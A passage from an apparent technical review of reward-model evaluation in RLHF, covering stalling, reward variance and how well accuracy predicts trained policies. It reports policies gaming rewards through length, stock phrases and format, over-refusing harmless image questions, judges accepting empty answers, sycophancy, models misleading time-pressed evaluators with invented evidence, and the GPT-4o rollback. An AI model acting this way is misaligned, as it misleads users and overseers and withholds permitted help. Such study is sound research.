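Shang and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with five responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. The mediocre response starts with a probability of 0.5, the best with 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, and the bad ones share the rest equally. One set of runs used the true rewards. The other changed only the mediocre response's reward, from 0.8 to −1. The table applies the growth formula to the start of training, with the best response at a probability of 0.05.

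| Response | Initial probability | Advantage, true rewards | Growth rate, true rewards | Advantage, altered score | Growth rate, altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.085 | 1.9 | +0.122 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.265 | −0.1 | −0.023 |
| Each bad response | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.285 | −0.1 | +0.012 |

With the true rewards, the best response has the largest advantage but initially loses probability, because the mediocre one is ten times as likely. In the simulation, the policy concentrated on the mediocre response and stayed there for a long time. With the altered score, the policy moved directly to the best response. The delay under the true rewards was longer when the best response started with a lower probability, and the same pattern appeared when the simulation estimated gradients from samples.

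Theorem 1 of the paper states the result in general form. It assumes that:

- each response has its own independent logit;
- one response is best, one is mediocre with a positive reward, and all the others share a reward of zero or less;
- the bad responses have a small initial probability within a set range, and the best response is sufficiently rare.

According to the theorem, if the best response is rare enough, training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on the altered one to come within some small distance of the best possible reward.

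The guaranteed speedup grows only slowly as the best response becomes rarer. If p is the initial probability of the best response, the time is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most proportional to p^(−1) with the altered one. The difference between these bounds has no limit, but their ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best response a million times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio by a factor of about 2.9. The conditions are also narrow. For the rewards in the simulation, the best response must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad responses with a total probability between 4% and 8%. The simulation is far outside this range and training still stalls, so the effect isn't limited to the conditions the proof covers.

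The effect of a reward error also depends on how similar the responses are. If the features of the best and mediocre responses point in opposing directions, raising the probability of the mediocre one lowers that of the best one, and the policy may never reach it. If the features are similar, raising the probability of the mediocre response can help the policy reach the best one. If they are extremely similar, the policy may even need the mediocre response to receive its mediocre score in order to reach the best one.

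Harmful errors come in two forms. The familiar one is reward hacking, which becomes possible when a bad response scores higher than the best response. The other follows from Theorem 1 with the two reward functions exchanged. If a bad response is more likely than the best one and wrongly gets a score between the policy's average and the best response's score, the policy can stall around it. Model 3 from the previous section makes this kind of error by giving the worst response, A, a score of 2 when the policy's average is 1.4. The first push on A's logit is 0.24, compared with 0.16 for the best response, even though the model ranks the best response first.

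### Partial credit

Stalling matters for reward design whenever a task has several requirements. A designer could give credit for each requirement met or only for meeting all of them. If only complete success has value, partial credit is a reward error that gives intermediate scores to failed attempts.

Shang and colleagues tested both designs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the binary reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Training ran for 1,000 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples a group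 of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

When the model initially followed one instruction noticeably more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. The binary reward taught both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the model initially followed the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models.

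The binary reward is unreliable because a group of samples may not include a successful response. If one response in a thousand follows both instructions, a group of 96 samples contains no such response 91% of the time. The binary reward gives every response in that group a score of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy does not change. With partial credit, the same group still moves the policy towards following the easier instruction.

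Unequal difficulty does not always cause stalling. For some other pairs with very different starting levels, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, and for some of these pairs the binary reward failed. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported ones that showed representative behavior, so the results do not show how common each outcome is. They also cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to the binary reward did better than the binary reward alone when the model almost never succeeded completely at the start.

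### Reward variance

A reward model can also slow training without making any ranking errors. Razin and colleagues explain this through reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. When it is low, the reward model gives nearly the same score to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

When each output has its own logit, the squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)²A(y)². Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the sum of π(y)A(y)², which is the reward variance. When the variance is close to zero, the objective is therefore almost flat and training is slow.

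Razin and colleagues show that, for general language-model policies, the small initial gradient cannot grow quickly during training because the higher derivatives also vanish. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

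Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas variance depends on the gaps between them. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still make learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. Another reward model can give one good response a score of 1 and rank the others in the wrong order with scores near 0. Its accuracy is close to zero, but the policy moves to the good response in time inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

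To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold model. They trained five reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labeled, varying the share of prompts with on-policy pairs. They made a sixth by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved every ranking. They then put all the reward models on a common overall scale.

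| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with perfect rankings and compressed scores raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. For roughly the first pass over the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores. With longer training, the gold score under the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained on accurate models also reached a given gold score at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

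Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold score after half a pass over the prompts. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on other responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In replications with a smaller policy, different fine-tuning data, another gold model or another way of scaling the rewards, the correlation between variance and gold-score increase was only 0.26 to 0.41.

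The compressed model slows learning and also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Dividing all the scores for a prompt by 1,000 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient β by 1,000. The experiment used β = 0.05, so on half of the prompts even the exact optimum would have stayed close to the starting policy, and more training could not have changed that. Razin and colleagues report that changing β did not noticeably alter the trends, which suggests that slow learning was the main cause within their three passes.

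When the variance of the scores is low, noise may dominate gradient estimates made from samples. Multiplying all the scores by a constant is not a simple remedy, because it amplifies the noise too. In preliminary tests, this scaling did not change the trends.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance and advantage both depend on what the policy is likely to produce. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to response P, and another only to an equally good response Q. A policy that often produces P but almost never Q learns quickly from the first model, while the second gives it a nearly constant score. The reverse holds for a policy that often produces Q but almost never P. Razin and colleagues prove that the better reward model can differ between two policies that start with the same average true reward.

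Their experiments with four public reward models gave mixed support. For three policies with about 1 billion parameters, a different reward model produced the largest gold-score increase each time, although one lead was within the variation between runs. For three policies with about 3 billion parameters, the same reward model came first every time. One reward model had the highest variance for all six policies. It always produced the largest increase in its own score but never the largest in the gold score, because it was less accurate on the policies' responses.

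Shang and colleagues found a starker case when they trained four policies against each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the gold model. One small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of the test comparisons correctly. Training against it raised the gold score of OLMo-2-1B-SFT by 0.28, more than any other reward model, but lowered the gold score of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.95 and that of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 0.97. Results like these led Shang and colleagues to propose versions of ranking accuracy that take the policy into account.

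### The path and the optimum

High initial variance does not guarantee fast learning. In the five-response simulation, the variance starts at 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the altered score, yet the altered score leads to the best response sooner. With the true rewards, the variance falls to 0.0004 by the time the mediocre response has 99% of the probability and the best has 1%.

These results seem to conflict with the claim in *Chasing the Tail* that only errors among the best responses matter, but that claim describes the optimum, where a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. Early in training, the size of the update on a response depends on its probability times its advantage, and most of the probability may lie on middling responses. Errors on common responses that score above the average then determine how the policy first changes. Errors among the highest-scoring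 responses matter more as the policy gets closer to the optimum. The Pythia runs fit this account, since the policies trained with less accurate reward models led at first and levelled off sooner.

The simulation's helpful error has no advantage once training is complete. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, the optimal policy for the true rewards has an average true reward of 0.84 and a KL divergence of 0.6 nats from the starting policy. The optimal policy for the altered score averages 0.99, but its divergence is 2.9 nats, which amounts to a regret of 0.42 if performance includes the penalty. Training on the true rewards with a smaller β could reach at least the same average at that divergence. A reward-model loss based on regret at the optimum would therefore penalize this error, while one based on the true reward after a short training run could favor it.

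## How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Two reward models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies, but theory does not show how often they do. Researchers have measured this by optimizing policies against many reward models and comparing the results with each model's accuracy. Accuracy predicts the results fairly well for best-of-n but poorly for reinforcement learning, especially among reward models that are already decent.

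### Reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models by fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels each time. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The policy also started as the Llama 3 model, and they optimized it by best-of-n with n = 1,280 and by PPO without a KL penalty.

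They measured how much of the attainable improvement each proxy delivered:

(J(π_r) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is the average gold score and π* is the policy optimized directly on the gold model. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, so higher values mean lower regret. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons, and optimized the policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts.

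The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to noticeably different policies. The design also favors accuracy as a predictor, because randomly flipping labels mainly changes how noisy a reward model is, whereas reward models from different developers can make different kinds of error. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the labels, the correlation for best-of-n was much lower than when they varied the base model, possibly because the reward models trained on different amounts of data were so similar in accuracy.

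They also worked out what accuracy would reveal if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, a fixed share of any increase in the proxy score is real. They computed the relationship numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

real share = cos²(180° × (1 − accuracy)).

With 75% accuracy, half of the increase in the proxy score is real, and with 90% accuracy, about 90% is. The best-of-n results did not fit this model, in which accuracy alone determines how far the gold score lags behind the proxy score. The gold score hardly fell as optimization continued when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the gold model was the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Independent normal noise cannot cause such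 a fall, so the errors must have been related to the responses in some other way.

### Changing the test set

Wen and colleagues found little evidence that accuracy is a better predictor when measured on the policy's own responses, although it should be if errors on those responses matter most. When they replaced RewardBench's responses with samples from the initial policy, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n.

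The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted sampled responses by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive comparisons were between middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and between good and middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward responses with higher gold scores. This fits the result in *Chasing the Tail* that errors on high-scoring responses matter more as optimization gets stronger.

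Other changes to the test set had smaller or less consistent effects:

- **More responses per prompt.** Using five responses instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With a fixed budget of human comparisons, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.
- **Matching prompts.** For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with results on mathematics.
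- **Calibration.** The gap between a reward model's implied preference probabilities and the observed frequencies was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable. In a separate set of runs, the correlation was 0.48 without a penalty, 0.67 with β = 0.05 and 0.63 with β = 0.1. The runs without a penalty nominally repeated the main experiment, where the correlation was 0.61, so differences of about 0.1 may come from variation between training runs.

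### Public benchmarks

Testing a reward model by running RLHF with it takes a lot of compute, so developers usually choose one by its benchmark score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to predict the trained language model's performance from tasks that take less compute, such as matching human preferences and recognizing correct answers.

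*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction with 113 reward models. In most of its benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores about 25%. The reward models also chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The outcome was the chosen responses' score on these tests, so no gold reward model was needed. Benchmark scores correlated with outcomes at 0.87.

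The relationship was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same initial policy with 17 reward models, using the same prompts and a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Before training, the policy's average test score was 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, about level with a policy trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimization, which scored 60.3. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which hides any later decline and may have made the reward models look more alike.

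Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. Performance dropped when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n performance well and PPO performance poorly. Malik and colleagues concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient, and advised developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

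Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that existing benchmarks correlate weakly with the performance of optimized policies. But a benchmark that closely matches the intended use can predict performance better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training a Tulu policy with GRPO against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

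How a benchmark combines its results may matter too. The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict the trained policy better than its average results do. That would make sense if optimization exploits a reward model's weak points, which an average can hide.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues tried to improve the metric itself. Their harm-aware ranking accuracy ignores wrong rankings that should be harmless because the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average. It is the share of examples in which

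(highest score of any dispreferred response) < max(score of the preferred response, V̄(x)),

where V̄(x) is the reward model's average score for responses that the initial policy gives to prompt x, estimated from ten samples. Ordinary accuracy leaves out V̄(x). Suppose the preferred response scores 1 and the other scores 2. Ordinary accuracy always counts this as an error, while the harm-aware version counts it only if the policy's average is 2 or lower.

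Shang and colleagues also tested versions of both metrics that give more weight to examples whose responses the initial policy is more likely to produce.

They compared all four metrics on the runs described earlier, which used four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, 13 reward models and ArmoRM as the gold model. The optimizer was RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. They kept the training settings fixed, normalized the scores of every reward model and averaged three runs for each combination. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts, using ArmoRM's preferences as labels.

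The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the increase in gold score, calculated from their published results.

| Initial policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware | Accuracy, weighted | Harm-aware, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
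| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The harm-aware version clearly predicted better for the two Llama models. For the Qwen model it made almost no difference, because the dispreferred responses rarely scored below the policy's average. No correlation reached 0.4, and with only 13 reward models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so the table is weak evidence for any ranking of the metrics. Shang and colleagues did find similar trends with another set of prompts and with GPT models as judges.

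Harm-aware accuracy also did not predict the worst failure in the experiment. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had a harm-aware accuracy of 85.0%, close to the median, but the policy trained against it beat its starting point in only 0.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

The correlation depended more on the choice of gold model than on the choice of metric. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct experiment with a Skywork reward model in place of ArmoRM, the correlation was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models now belonged to the same series as the gold model, and they were the top five in both harm-aware accuracy and gold-score increase. The correlation was therefore probably higher partly because models in the series share preferences.

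The test prompts also mattered. When Shang and colleagues kept ArmoRM's labels but measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the correlations were negative.

### What the weighting result means

Weighting examples by the policy's probabilities improved both metrics for OLMo, lowered both for Qwen and had mixed effects for the Llama models. Shang and colleagues infer that improbable responses are not the main reason why accuracy predicts so poorly, at least for these data and models.

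This is a reason for caution about trying to improve a reward model by giving more weight to comparisons that the policy is likely to produce. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the weights in this test varied much less than the real probabilities. Shang and colleagues used the average probability per token (a geometric mean) to avoid numerical problems and a bias against long responses. If two 300-token responses have averages of 0.5 and 0.4, the first gets only 1.25 times the weight of the second, although the policy is about 10²⁹ times as likely to produce it.

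The weights also came from the policy before training, while the regret formula depends on the policy after training. Reweighting a fixed set of comparisons cannot reveal errors on responses outside that set. A loss that uses fresh samples from the policy could still work where this weighting failed, though Wen and colleagues' mixed results with such samples suggest that they don't always help.

### Judges that write their verdicts

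The experiments so far mostly used reward models that output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that answer directly with judges that reason first, on short stories.

Raychev and colleagues' gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. Its predictions matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The researchers used its predictions to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online direct preference optimization. In this method, the current policy writes two stories for each prompt, and the judge picks the one to reinforce. The gold model then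 compared stories from different policies and training stages, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but were usually worse for training. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The exception was the smallest policy, trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge. Across all eight settings, the answer-only judges' policies peaked an average of 126 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means they would win about two-thirds of comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their peak rating by the end of training, 130 points on average compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

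Accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the trained policy, even within a single training run of the judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later version with 82.3%.

These results do not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse for training, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold model is also an answer-only Qwen3 judge and may favor policies trained by similar judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is inconclusive. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories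 from the answer-only policy at its peak had the same opening line, so a high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing.

One possible explanation is that a reasoning judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, which then fail on new responses. Raychev and colleagues did not test this, but *R-Align* (2026) offers some evidence. Across three benchmarks, the accuracy of generative judges correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies they trained. A score that also accounted for the quality of the judge's reasoning correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. On one of these benchmarks, all the judges scored between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy could hardly predict differences between their policies. Some of the judges were also developed in the same paper, so the new score needs testing on judges from elsewhere.

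### From a better metric to a better loss

All these metrics judge a reward model by how it scores individual responses, whereas regret depends on how good whole policies are. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, a metric that compares policies directly. The method generates a ranking of policies in which each is guaranteed to improve on the one before, then measures how well the reward model's preferences among those policies agree with the ranking. It requires neither the true reward nor a training run for each reward model.

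The coefficient evaluated reward models better than existing metrics in grid worlds and continuous control tasks. Wang and colleagues did not test it on language models. Policies would be harder to rank reliably there because, for example, later checkpoints from an RLHF run are not always better than earlier ones.

Ordinary accuracy separates bad reward models from decent ones, so a loss that improves it is useful up to a point. Beyond that point, gains in accuracy are a weak predictor of how good the policy trained by reinforcement learning will be. This is a good reason to doubt that the Bradley-Terry average is the best training target, since it gives developers no way to favor the improvements that would help the policy.

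But a metric that predicts better would not necessarily make a better loss. Researchers measured these correlations on reward models that were not trained to score well on the metric, and the correlations may not hold for reward models that are. For example, a reward model could reach 100% harm-aware accuracy without learning anything about which responses people prefer. If it gives every response in the labelled data a score of 0 and the policy's own responses an average score of 1, every dispreferred response falls below the policy's average. This is possible whenever the labelled responses come from other language models and differ recognizably from the policy's own.

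A correlation across reward models can also have a common cause. For instance, a larger base model may improve both the metric and the trained policy, in which case raising the metric by other means might not improve the policy. The direct test of a new loss is to train one reward model with it and another with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the same data and base model, and compare the policies they produce.

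## Which reward errors optimizers have exploited

Giving harmful errors more weight in the loss requires knowing which errors are harmful, and the most direct evidence comes from policies that have already been trained. In most documented cases, the error involves a feature that a policy can add to almost any response, such as extra length, agreement with the user or a stock phrase.

### Length

The bias toward long responses appeared as early as Stiennon and colleagues' reward model for summaries, which undervalued edits that made a summary shorter. Singhal and colleagues later found that responses grew longer over RLHF training and that length accounted for a large part of the measured gains, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

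Recent reward models still tend to give longer responses higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between a response's length and its score in one case. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO against a length-biased reward doubled the average length of its answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to remove the advantage of length, answers averaged 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Across their experiments, the rescaled reward improved chat quality at least about as much as the ordinary one, so the extra length had added little to quality.

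The size of a length bias depends on the responses used to measure it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes experiments by Park and colleagues with direct preference optimization, in which the reward implied by the trained policy correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's own responses. An explicit length penalty made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implied reward on the policy's samples in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty. An average over the preference data would reflect little of this error.

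*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, explains that testing the reward model offline and correcting it in advance often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. The team instead monitored length throughout training and made adjustments when answers grew longer without improving.

Responses can grow longer without a reward error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, attributes some of the growth to losses that average over tokens, which favor long correct answers over short ones even when the reward is accurate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the same model's responses grew longer when it was trained on one mixture of data and became much shorter when it was trained on a part of that mixture. Longer answers can also be a sign of real learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*,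 trained a small model on mathematics problems, once with a learned judge and once with the answer key. In both runs, average length on a test set rose from 837 to about 1,050 tokens, and accuracy rose equally in the two runs. Identifying exploitation therefore requires a comparison run with a better reward, or a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model.

### Formatting and stock phrases

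A reward error can also spread a narrow verbal habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

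The habit also spread to responses that the signal never scored, with mentions rising during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit when developers reuse the model's own responses as examples to imitate, and it found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. This case is difficult for a loss that weights errors by their effect, because much of the effect appeared on prompts where the faulty signal did not apply.

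Rewards for format are especially easy to satisfy without doing the task. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, although a faulty answer extractor can produce the same curves. Learned judges can also encourage formulaic writing, such as the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

### Rewarded failures in multimodal training

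Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the gain in reward came from responses that a stronger judge rejected. They trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse risky ones. The judge, or oracle, was a much larger model from the same family, used as a stand-in for the true reward.

The simplest training reward scored only the structure of a response and favored refusals. A second version also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added keywords for objects in the image and a penalty for hallucinated objects. The table shows the percentage of responses that the oracle classified as reward hacking.

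| Policy size (parameters) | Structure only | With answer keywords | With answer and image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

With the structure-only reward, the smallest policy's reward kept rising while the oracle's rating of its responses fell. The policy had learned to refuse too much. Larger policies did better, but the oracle still rated 54.9% of the largest one's responses worse than those of the supervised model that training started from. With answer keywords, that figure was 26.4%, even though the average response improved.

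Yao and colleagues then looked only at responses that earned more training reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt. Reward hacking was more common among these than among all responses, for both the smallest and the largest policy and for both of the first two rewards, so the gains in reward were concentrated on responses that the oracle rejected. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates failures. This comparison alone cannot prove that, because the starting model's response may already have been a failure, but the fall in rated quality under the structure-only reward also supports their conclusion.

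Checking for image keywords increased hacking at every size, because a policy can mention an object without using the image. On a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues added a check by a model that could see the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the opposite results to how reliable each check was, though the tasks also differed. Policies also exploited format on the chart task. When they were rewarded for format alone, reward rose by a factor of 4.7 and accuracy by a factor of 1.1.

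In a deliberately extreme test of fixed templates, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other response lost 1. In the worst configurations, the model eventually produced almost nothing but that phrase.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Language models that check answers against a reference solution can accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence surged. It had learned to write only a generic opening line, which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, consistently marked as correct.

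They then gave a range of judges ten empty responses of punctuation or stock openings. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judge from the collapsed run accepted them 51% of the time on average, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model accepted them 66% of the time. The rate was 10% for GPT-4o and below 1% for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, since it usually contains only complete attempts.

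A modest amount of targeted data largely removed the error. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labeled them as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained without these fragments accepted one stock opening on 10.9% of questions in its worst test set. A judge trained from the same base model with the fragments accepted it on 2.0%, although that opening was not among them. The new judge still agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging for concentrating training on harmful errors, but Zhao and colleagues already knew which error to target.

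### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases it. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the others. At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the share of agreeing responses changes by

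p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x).

When optimization is weak, the share of responses that agree rises from its initial value p by roughly p(1 − p)/β times the gap in average score between those responses and the rest. Suppose 30% of responses agree at first and each scores 0.5 points more than the rest. At β = 1, the share rises to 41%. If only 1% agree at first, it rises to 1.6%.

The average gap does not determine whether agreement becomes more common under stronger optimization. Suppose all responses that correct the user score 1, while 99% of those that agree score 0 and 1% score 4. If 30% of responses agree at the start, that share falls to about 20% at β = 1 but rises to 64% at β = 0.5, where optimization is stronger, because exponential weighting makes the few high scores outweigh all the others.

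Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. As predicted, when best-of-n sampling from an instruction-tuned policy used more samples, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

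Reward models may favor agreeing with the user because their labels do, in which case reweighting the loss would not help. With unlimited data and a Bradley-Terry model that fits the labelers' preferences exactly, the gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds by which labelers prefer the agreeing ones. The reward model then makes no error in predicting its labels. Earlier research that Shapira and colleagues cite found that people tend to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. Persuasive but misleading responses raise a similar problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, models trained with RLHF have learned to mislead human evaluators who are short of time, for example by inventing or cherry-picking evidence.

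Shapira and colleagues propose instead to subtract β · log(m₁/m₀) from the score of every agreeing response whenever that amount is positive. This keeps agreement at its starting level with the smallest possible change to the optimized policy. In the last example, the correction at β = 0.5 is 0.71 points. They did not train a policy with this correction, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which optimization might also exploit.

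### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI describes the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

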